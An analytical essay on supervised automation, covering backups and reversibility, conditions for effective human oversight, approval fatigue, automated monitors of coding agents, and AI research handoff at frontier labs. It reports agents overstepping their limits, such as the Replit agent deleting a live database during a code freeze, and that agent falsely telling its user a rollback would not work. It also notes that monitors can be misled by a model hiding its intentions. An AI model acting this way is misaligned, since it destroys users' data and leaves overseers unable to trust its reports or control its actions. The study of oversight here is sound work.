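Keeping backups for too short a time can be expensive. Suppose an error costs $50,000 if it is permanent and $500 if the shop can restore a backup, and restoration works 95% of the time. With seven-day backups and a constant detection rate, the shop catches and reverses about 59% of errors, so the average error costs about 0.59 × $500 + 0.41 × $50,000 ≈ $20,800. With 30-day backups, the average falls to about $3,700, most of it from failed restorations.

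Even a successful restoration takes more work the longer it is delayed. If the shop takes 100 orders a day, restoring a five-day-old copy removes 500 orders that staff must then re-enter from other records. Harm also accumulates before anyone notices the error, for example if a wrong price stays on the website all week.

So the argument holds for the shop's 30-minute block, which does little harm and ends even if no one notices it. It is much weaker for changes to stored data, where an error can stay hidden for weeks.

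### The Replit deletion and later cases

To undo an error, people need to notice it and know that they can reverse it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

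The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback did work. Replit's rollback covers the entire development environment, including database changes and people's own edits, according to a description quoted by The Stack.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases makes the error less likely, while a better rollback system makes it easier to undo.

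The data would have stayed lost if Lemkin had believed the agent. The probability of a successful undo therefore has to include the chance that the person in charge knows an undo is possible and tries it. Regular rollback drills would help, as would a written recovery procedure that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

In April 2026, a single request deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a car rental software company, in nine seconds, according to its founder, Crane. The cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, and the newest other copy was three months old, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). Botcrawl reports that PocketOS began rebuilding its records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

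Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its 48-hour delayed deletion. A 48-hour delay is long enough to catch a missing production database, which customers notice within minutes, but it would do little for the slow errors in the table above. PocketOS also depended on a recovery that its own staff couldn't carry out and had no reason to count on.

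Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes another database deletion, from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. In another 2026 case, a coding agent allegedly wiped a developer's files in under two minutes (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). News reports favor the worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how often such deletions happen. But they suggest that a person watching live may have no time to intervene, in which case recovery depends on copies the agent can't reach.

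### Hard cases

Goujon requires every action that a system executes autonomously to be reversible. Taken literally, this would prevent a system from sending any email autonomously. The sender can cancel a message while it waits in an outbox, but once someone has read it, the sender can only send a correction. That may be enough if the message gave a wrong delivery date, but it won't be if the message told a customer's employer about a debt.

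**A data leak** can be undone only to the extent that people can make the data worthless, which is possible for an access key but not for a patient's medical history. In an example from the Cordon paper, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarizes them and drafts a message to the team's chat channel. If the message goes out with the key in it, staff can cancel the key and issue a new one, which limits the damage as long as nobody has used the leaked key yet.

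A wrongly blocked customer regains access after 30 minutes, so the block is reversible if G means access to the shop. But if the customer wanted concert tickets that sold out in ten minutes, regaining access doesn't restore the chance to buy them, and the block was irreversible in the sense that mattered. Whoever approves the template should therefore consider what people might need to do during the block.

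Zheng and colleagues classify committing code to a repository as reversible and running commands for an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Closing a valve doesn't separate chemicals that have already reacted. Operators may still be able to bring the plant to a safe state, so the action can be reversible with respect to safety even though the batch is lost. A code commit can also have effects that reverting it doesn't undo. If a company's software automatically deploys each commit, a faulty one can cause customers to be charged the wrong amount before anyone reverts it.

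Many reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change. Reversing the whole sequence means undoing every step, starting with the last, and each undo takes time, costs money and can fail. If each undo has a 99% chance of success, and failures are independent, the chance of reversing all of a 100-step sequence is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each undo takes ten minutes, reversing the sequence takes almost 17 hours.

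One action can also make another irreversible. Staff can replace a deleted backup as long as the database exists, and restore a deleted database as long as a backup exists. An agent that deletes both destroys the data, although a fixed list might label each deletion "reversible". A system should therefore check before each action that the action can still be undone, and count the total time and cost of reversing everything it has done so far.

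## What human supervision must consist of

Backups and undo steps help only if someone notices that something has gone wrong. Supervised automation, by definition, has people who monitor the system and can stop or correct it, but putting an analyst on duty doesn't guarantee that they will monitor it or intervene. The analyst may lack information, time or authority, or may stop paying attention because the system is almost always right.

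### Monitoring, intervening and effectiveness

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organization has assigned the job to particular people and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to glance at the dashboard doesn't count as an overseer.

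In this account, monitoring means looking for cues that something is wrong, and it can fail in three ways. The cue may be unavailable, for example if the online shop's dashboard lists blocked addresses but not how many customers share each one. The analyst may miss it in a long log. Or the analyst may notice it but misread it, perhaps by assuming that a sudden drop in logins means an attack has ended when the system has locked out a university.

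To intervene, an overseer must be able to act, and the action must be workable at that moment. Ability includes authority, skill, willingness and coordination with other overseers. Even an analyst with all of these may hesitate to switch off the shop's response system during an attack, because that would leave the shop unprotected. A button that lifts a single block is much easier to use.

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. At the least demanding level, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next level, they detect errors the system hasn't flagged. At the most demanding level, people and the system together do better than either would alone, which also requires people to leave the system's correct actions in place. For example, an analyst who lifted every block would correct the mistaken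 ones but also let every blocked attacker back in.

### Layers and roles

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into three layers that work on different timescales. In the real-time layer, people stop or change individual outputs before those outputs do harm. In the systemic layer, people study results across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts.

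Supervised automation needs the real-time layer, because the other two usually act too late to stop an action under way. But real-time overseers often can't fix the cause of a problem. For example, the shop's analyst can lift the block on the university, but the systemic layer is responsible for changing the template that caused it.

Ghanem instead divides the work by authority, into three roles that discussions of oversight often run together.

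| Role | Authority | What the role requires | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approves or performs individual actions | Skill at the task, the evidence, and enough time for each decision | The analyst deciding whether to isolate a server |
| Supervisor | Adjusts the action envelope within policy, monitors the system, halts it and audits samples | An overview of the whole process | The analyst watching blocks and restarts |
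| Accountable owner | Decides what the system is for and what it may do without approval, and answers for the results | Independence from the team that builds or runs the system | A director outside the security team |

One person can hold two of these roles, but each takes attention away from the other. While the analyst studies the evidence for isolating a server, nobody is watching the blocks. Adding people doesn't always solve this. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

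### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
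- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Causal power rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes the software equivalent, a review step that records a rejection but doesn't prevent the rejected action from running. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and AI agents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, someone recognized the problem, but their attempt to stop the system or take over didn't restore human control. These counts cover only known failures, so we can't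 use them to estimate how often stop controls fail in ordinary use.

Sterz and colleagues also consider self-control missing when a job is so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind on it. Telling the analyst to concentrate won't fix that, so *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to research on what makes work motivating and satisfying.

Intentions can be unsuitable without being malicious. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who seem less suitable. People who use AI agents often have a similar conflict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the same person usually has to supervise the agent and get their own work done with it. Accountability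 can also weaken oversight, because overseers who must file a report each time they override the system may override it less often than they should.

In this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. If a company gives an analyst hundreds of requests and no useful information about them, the analyst can't supervise effectively and doesn't deserve the blame for what gets through. People seem to sense this. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less influence on a crash than participants who had one.

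The conditions help explain why supervision failed, but are hard to apply in advance. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because that depends on the setting. An analyst may appear to have everything necessary and still miss most errors, so we also need evidence of how people perform.

### Why reliable systems are hard to supervise

Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, yet they still have to step in when it fails, which is often in the hardest cases.

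Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later evidence in 2010. By Ghanem's account, they found that complacency affected experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions did little to prevent it. Complacency isn't simply laziness, because it is reasonable to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. Each time nothing bad happens, the habit gets stronger, which Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Making a system more reliable can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

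Recent experiments show something similar with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

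Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is thus a poor guide to whether the supervision is working.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An overseer's knowledge of the work therefore probably matters more than familiarity with the tool.

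A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so the true effect could be much weaker. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after they saw how their earlier solutions had done. That could be due to the feedback or just to practice.

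These participants reviewed finished code, whereas those in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) supervised agents live on websites designed to manipulate users. Supervision helped, largely because people cautiously stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on a split screen, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result.

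Professional developers also take shortcuts when overseeing agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers and identifies four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the results. Some developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anyone who made the second assumption would miss the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

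*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* goes further and argues that overseeing AI gradually destroys the skills oversight requires. This is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument. But some of the evidence the paper cites comes from people using AI for other purposes, such as writing essays. That evidence doesn't show how quickly overseers lose their skills, or whether regular practice would prevent the loss.

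### What approval rates can and can't tell us

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that hardly anyone reads the prompts.

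*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate AI agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, which the company offers only as an illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where they needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 (99%). That rate was higher than that of Anthropic's users, yet in a separate test the reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Telling a good reviewer from a careless one therefore requires testing it with known errors, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its experiment.

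People's settings are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, about 5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had a rule in June 2026 that allowed every command. Another 43% had nearly as broad rules, such as allowing anything that runs through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one practitioner reported paying less attention because they had become used to the requests, and another because they were often in a rush to finish something.

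However, paying more attention to approval prompts wouldn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request, so the user lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

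### Approving every action or auditing a sample

A worked example helps test Ghanem's claim that auditing a sample catches more errors than approving every action. Suppose a system takes 400 actions a day, 2% of them wrong, and one reviewer works eight hours. Approving every action leaves 72 seconds for each. Auditing 40 leaves 12 minutes for each, but a random sample of 40 contains on average only 0.8 of the day's eight errors. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the sample, the audit finds 0.72 errors a day. Approving every action does better if the reviewer catches more than 9% of the day's errors (0.72 / 8).

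Approval might not meet even that low standard. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a reviewer handling 400 actions a day caught 17% of planted commands in the first 50 actions and 5% in the other 350, the average would be 6.5%.

| Arrangement | Catch rate among the actions reviewed | Errors found, out of 8 a day |
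|---|---|---|
| Approve all 400 | 13.6%, the average in Anthropic's experiment | 1.09 |
| Approve all 400 | 6.5%, if attention declines during the day | 0.52 |
| Audit 40 at random | 90% | 0.72 |
| Audit 40 at random | 39%, as with the silent defects | 0.32 |
| Audit 40 risky actions that include half of all errors | 90% | 3.6 |

So the random audit is better only if approval is very poor and the audit is very good. A 90% catch rate is probably optimistic. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time may have helped, but fixing a defect also takes time. Approval also has the advantage of stopping an error before it does harm, whereas an audit finds it afterward.

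Choosing the sample well makes a much bigger difference, as the last row shows. If a program can pick out 40 actions that include half of the errors, a good auditor finds 3.6 errors a day, and approval would have to catch 45% of errors to match that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying doubtful cases.

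Repeated faults are a better argument for auditing. Suppose all eight errors come from one badly written template. Each has about a 9% chance of being both randomly sampled and noticed by the auditor, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.91⁸, or about 53% a day and 98% over five days. An approver with a 6.5% catch rate has a 42% chance each day, and one with a 13.6% rate has a 69% chance. Auditing therefore doesn't detect the fault much faster than approval does, and may be slower. Its advantage is that an auditor with 12 minutes can trace the error to the template, while an approver with 72 seconds can do little more than reject the action.

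Fixing the template stops all eight errors a day. The auditor has a 53% chance of finding the problem each day, so finding it takes about two days on average, during which roughly 15 errors occur. An approver who catches 13.6% of errors but only rejects individual actions would let through about 138 of the 160 errors in 20 working days.

An audit has only a 9% chance of finding an error that happens once, and the damage may be permanent by the time it does, so irreversible actions still need approval. Ghanem's claim covers only actions within well-defined bounds. A small random sample also gives a poor estimate of how common errors are. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

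### Does the check have to be human?

Because people catch so few errors, one could argue that a system needs an independent check, but not necessarily a human one. Ghanem calls this the strongest objection to the case for human oversight and concedes much of it. Some programs test software for certain flaws without using a language model, so they don't share its blind spots. In one experiment Ghanem cites, having three AI-written versions of a program vote on each result reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities under rules that prohibited human help.

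Anthropic's experiment also supports the objection. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those (5%). If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked more innocent to people. In any case, adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. Ghanem notes that people lose independence when they see the machine's verdict first, and recommends that they record their own judgment before seeing it.

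Machine checks also have serious limits. In March 2026, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer, and caution that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

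Both companies use their own models to check their own agents, so an agent and its checker may miss the same errors. Anthropic reduces one source of this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the checker, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

Ghanem replies to the objection by identifying three functions that should remain with people even if machines do most of the checking.

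Human supervision must include **authority over goals**, because checking an action against a rule can't settle whether the rule is what people want. Even if a perfect checker confirmed that every block followed the shop's template, the company would still have to decide whether stopping an attack is worth locking out a university's students.

**Accountability.** Current laws and governance frameworks hold people and organizations responsible for an AI system's risks. Ghanem acknowledges that this argument depends on those laws and frameworks, which a country could change.

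**The power to halt.** An attacker who has compromised a model may also have compromised every check that relies on it, so someone needs a way to stop the system from outside. An independent program can trigger the stop, but a person has to set the program's thresholds and decide whether to trust it.

The argument about goals seems the most durable, because it is about who is entitled to decide and doesn't depend on people being more accurate than machines. The argument about halting is a weaker reason to have someone on duty, since Ghanem allows a program to do the stopping. None of the three arguments requires a person to approve every action.

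For the shop, this favors an automated check on every block, which frees the analyst to handle escalations, watch the running totals and audit a sample chosen mostly by risk. The analyst must still learn of problems soon enough to use the stop control. If the company relied on the automated check alone, it might make fewer mistakes than it does now, but its system would be fully autonomous.

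## Whether the properties define a distinct and stable category

The strictest way to use the proposed properties is as a definition, under which a system is supervised automation if and only if it has bounded scope, action templates, escalation and reversibility, and people supervise it effectively. This definition is correct only if each of the five conditions is necessary, so that a system lacking any one of them falls outside the category, and the five together are sufficient, so that any system meeting them all belongs to it.

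So far we have used a working definition of supervised automation as a system that acts within preset limits while people monitor it and can stop or correct it. We can test both claims against this definition.

### Removing one property at a time

Suppose a robot cuts bone along a path a surgeon has approved, while the surgeon watches with a foot on a stop pedal. Nobody can undo a cut, but this is still supervised automation, because the surgeon can stop a small error before it becomes a serious one. If the cutter moves 2 millimeters a second and the surgeon reacts in half a second, a stray cut is 1 millimeter long when it stops. At 20 millimeters a second it would be 10 millimeters long, which could be enough to sever a nerve. An irreversible action can therefore be supervised if it is slow enough.

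Templates aren't necessary either. The STRATUS agents, which repair cloud services, have no fixed list of approved actions and may do anything that has an undo step. They would qualify as supervised automation if an engineer watched them and could halt them. A template is one way to write down an action envelope, and its main advantage is that people can review it.

It is harder to say whether escalation is necessary. A system can do without it only if its overseer can find the difficult cases some other way. Basic cruise control never hands the driver a decision, but the driver can see a slower car ahead and brake. The online shop's analyst can't see the whole situation. If the response system silently dropped every alert that matched no template, the analyst would supervise the blocks and restarts but wouldn't know about the attacks the system ignored.

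Suppose the shop gives an AI agent an administrator's password and no enforced limits, and has an analyst watch the screen. The working definition excludes this because nobody has set limits in advance. That requirement makes sense because some actions do their damage too quickly for an analyst to stop them. PocketOS lost its database and backups to a single request in nine seconds, and any action by an agent without limits might be similarly destructive.

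What these cases have in common is a race against time. Supervision can prevent lasting harm only if

**time to notice + time to intervene < time until the harm is permanent.**

Reversibility allows more time before harm becomes permanent. Escalation helps people notice problems sooner, and so do templates, because an analyst who knows what a normal block looks like can spot an odd one faster. Bounded scope excludes actions whose harm would become permanent before people could stop it. Of the four properties, only bounded scope seems strictly necessary. The others are common ways of making supervision workable, and other measures can sometimes replace them.

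### All four properties and nobody watching

Suppose the shop removes the requirement for an analyst on duty and runs its system overnight. The system still enforces its envelope, uses current templates, sets every block to expire and sends difficult cases to an on-call engineer, but the engineer is asleep. If it blocks the university at two in the morning, nobody knows until morning. The system has all four properties and is fully autonomous, so the properties alone don't make a system supervised.

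Adding "effective supervision" to the list solves this problem but leaves unclear how effective the supervision must be. If overseers had to catch most errors, the programmers who fixed only 39% of silent defects wouldn't count as supervising their coding agent. The same agent would also move in and out of the category as its user's attention varied.

Requiring that a person be able to supervise the system makes more sense than requiring that they succeed. A surgeon who overlooks a robot's wrong cut has supervised badly, but the robot hasn't become autonomous. An analyst who receives 10,000 notifications an hour can't supervise the system, even if assigned to do so. There is no sharp line between supervising badly and being unable to supervise.

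A better version of the thesis, close to the working definition, is that a system is supervised automation if and only if it executes actions itself within enforced limits and someone can actually stop or correct its consequential actions in time. The checklist is more useful for designing such systems than for deciding which systems belong to the category.

### Trading the properties against each other

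A checklist gives each property one vote, but a weakness in one can matter less if another is strong. Ghanem takes this approach for security work, using five criteria to decide how much autonomy an action may have:

- **Consequence** is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
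- **Verifiability** is whether a check exists that is independent of the model taking the action.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the AI system itself.

A second AI model counts as an independent check only if measurements support its independence. Ghanem divides the rate at which the checker misses the acting model's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the checker misses 30% of the acting model's errors and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the two models share blind spots.

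The criteria then set the highest level at which an organization may run each type of action.

| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | Undo is automatic and fast, consequences are minor, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| L3, bounded autonomy | There is no time for human review, and the action is easy to reverse or easy to verify; or it misses only one of the L4 conditions |
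| L2, approval of each action | Consequences are serious or the action is hard to reverse, and there is time for an informed review |
| L1, advice only | The action is hard to verify, and either its consequences are serious or attackers can influence it |
| People only | Changing the system's goals or envelope, accepting remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, or signing off an incident |

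The shop's 30-minute block is urgent and easy to reverse, so it can run at L3. But it arguably also meets the conditions for L1, because no program can confirm that an address belongs to an attacker, and someone on a campus network could trigger a block deliberately. Ghanem puts blocks that expire automatically at L3 but doesn't explain which row takes priority when two apply.

Another inconsistency is that the rule allows an urgent, easily verified action at L3 even if it is irreversible, whereas Ghanem elsewhere limits L3 to reversible actions. The stricter version seems safer because an independent check can still be wrong.

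Some urgent actions fit no level. If a production server is leaking customer data, isolating it needs approval, but there may be no time for a review. In that case, the machine can't isolate the server.

The trade-off view and the checklist have different uses. Ghanem's rule sets a ceiling on autonomy, and a company can always stay below it, for example by having someone watch an action that qualifies for L4. So we can't use the rule to determine whether a particular system is supervised. But it helps explain why the four properties so often appear together, since each makes it safer to let a system act without asking.

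### Why the middle might not last

Even a clearly defined category could be a temporary stage for the systems in it, as it is in some proposals. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) makes "supervised autonomy" the third of four stages. Agents at that stage carry out limited tasks under human review. At the fourth, "governed autonomy", they work more independently within rules that people can audit. Direct human involvement shrinks as the agents prove reliable.

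Ghanem expects drift even where nobody plans it. People stop checking a system that is usually right, as users of coding agents did when they switched to automatic approval. When a machine can act in seconds, a human approval step becomes a bottleneck that the organization will want to remove.

Competition adds to this pressure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic's figure that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing half of that waiting would cut a session to 60% of its original time, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the other half would cut it to 20%, tripling the speed again. The incentive to remove human steps is therefore strongest for the last ones. The figure probably overstates the gain, though, since a person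 can run several sessions at once and an idle session may hold up very little.

Loss of skill can make the change hard to reverse. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from an AI lab run by the bank Santander, uses the term "automation debt" for what builds up when a company automates one step after another. Each decision may look safe, but manual fallbacks deteriorate and going back becomes more expensive.

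Their protocol scores the risk of losing practical know-how from 0 to 1, and recommends keeping the human role if the score reaches 0.70. It assumes the score rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. A senior role that scores 0.56 today would reach 0.71 in five years, by which time the company might have nobody left in the role. The score's weights and annual increase are expert judgments, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how fast it develops.

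The protocol also issues a warning when a company has automated at least 80% of the working time in a process, unless regulations require a person at some step. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues treat such a requirement as an anchor that preserves a point from which the company can recover. The requirement would make the human step harder to remove, but it cancels the warning even if the person at that step has forgotten how to do the work. It could therefore remain in force after that person can no longer provide the supervision it was meant to protect.

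### Autonomy that a system can lose

Drift toward autonomy is easier to resist if systems are routinely returned to closer oversight. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes this for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. A system moves from continuous human monitoring to bounded autonomy only after a record of incident-free work, typically hundreds of successful operations. A safety incident or a broken limit automatically returns it to a lower level of autonomy. It can't advance again until people have found the root cause and confirmed that the fix works.

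(Its level names don't match the terms used here. "Supervised autonomy" in *Safe-SDL* is a higher level than bounded autonomy, with only periodic human oversight, so it would often fall outside the category.)

A system is demoted only if someone detects the incident. Suppose a system makes one error in every 1,000 operations, is promoted after 300 operations in a row with no detected error, and is demoted at the next detected error. If people detect every error, promotion takes about 350 operations on average and lasts for about 1,000, so the system spends 74% of its operations at the higher level. Now suppose people detect 90% of errors at the lower level but only 30% at the higher one, because they watch less closely there. The system then spends 91% of its operations at the higher level, although its error rate is the same.

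Revocable autonomy can therefore hide the problem it is supposed to correct. It works best when a separate program detects violations, such as a reactor exceeding its temperature limit, because the program monitors the system equally closely at every level of autonomy. It works less well for silent errors, such as a plausible but wrong analysis of an experiment.

Aircraft autopilots show that supervised automation can last for decades. Pilots still watch them, partly because an unnoticed fault could kill everyone on board. Maintaining this arrangement takes deliberate effort, and Ghanem recommends that organizations schedule regular practice without the machine to keep people competent.

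### AI research inside frontier companies

The most important current case is AI research. The companies that build the most capable models now use them to develop the next ones, so any drift there affects systems that many people will use. Pistillo and colleagues call the process "Handoff" and divide it into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. Handoff is complete when AI does all three without human involvement.

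The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They use a six-point scale that Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed for rating research tasks. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective.

| Rating | Division of work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2: not used, marginal or assists | AI does nothing, or helps while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | Under 10% |
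| 3: collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together | About 64–74% |
| 4: leads | AI completes most of a task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| 5: autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | None of the work measured |

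Anthropic reported the 26% figure and a total of more than 90% for ratings of 3 and above. The range for rating 3 follows from those two numbers.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but rating 4 still includes a person who supervises and approves, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the research runs without people. In their executive summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from it that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. The scale doesn't support that inference, and in the body of the report they write more cautiously that people still set the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model. Early signs of change include an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people only chose the direction.

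Review has moved further toward automation. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that dedicated human review covers at most about 0.0001% of the activity. This figure understates how much people supervise, because it leaves out the researchers who direct the agents and see their results. It still suggests that hardly anyone would notice a problem that both the monitors and the agent's user had missed.

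Supervisors also have to act on the problems they notice. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came from intervening, which faster monitors can't speed up.

By these measures, much of the work is still supervised automation, but it is moving closer to the upper limit of that category. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI development is increasingly delegated to AI, and adds that a system able to design its own successor without people does not yet exist and is not inevitable. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect to complete Handoff in 2027 or 2028.

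Outsiders can't easily check how far it has gone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually well-informed study by an outside evaluator with access to internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Some of the people responsible for the drift want to slow it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. The article discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

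This resembles the promotion rule in *Safe-SDL*, except that progress depends on the overseers' abilities as well as the system's record. That is an improvement because a clean record means little if nobody could have detected the errors. However, capability is hard to measure. Pachocki's suggested measures include pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Each company would also have to keep its promise while its competitors were tempted to move faster.

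### Should some systems leave the category?

Moving away from supervised automation may sometimes be the right choice, though so far it has looked like a failure of discipline. The best evidence is DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, which prohibited human help and required AI systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source software.

Of the 63 planted flaws, the finalists found 54 (86%) and, by DARPA's count, repaired 43 (68%). According to Ghanem, they also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and repaired 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. Having a person approve each step would have slowed the systems down, with no obvious benefit. Current systems could probably do better.

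The competition didn't include supervised teams working on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether removing people improved the results. It was also unusually well suited to full autonomy. The systems worked in a controlled setting, the organizers knew where the planted flaws were and could judge each repair, and a bad repair lost points rather than breaking software in use at a hospital. These conditions are close to Ghanem's for L4. Live systems would need more caution, such as releasing a repair to a few machines first, with automatic rollback. The result is strong evidence for full autonomy in finding flaws under controlled conditions, but much weaker evidence for it in running the systems that contain them.

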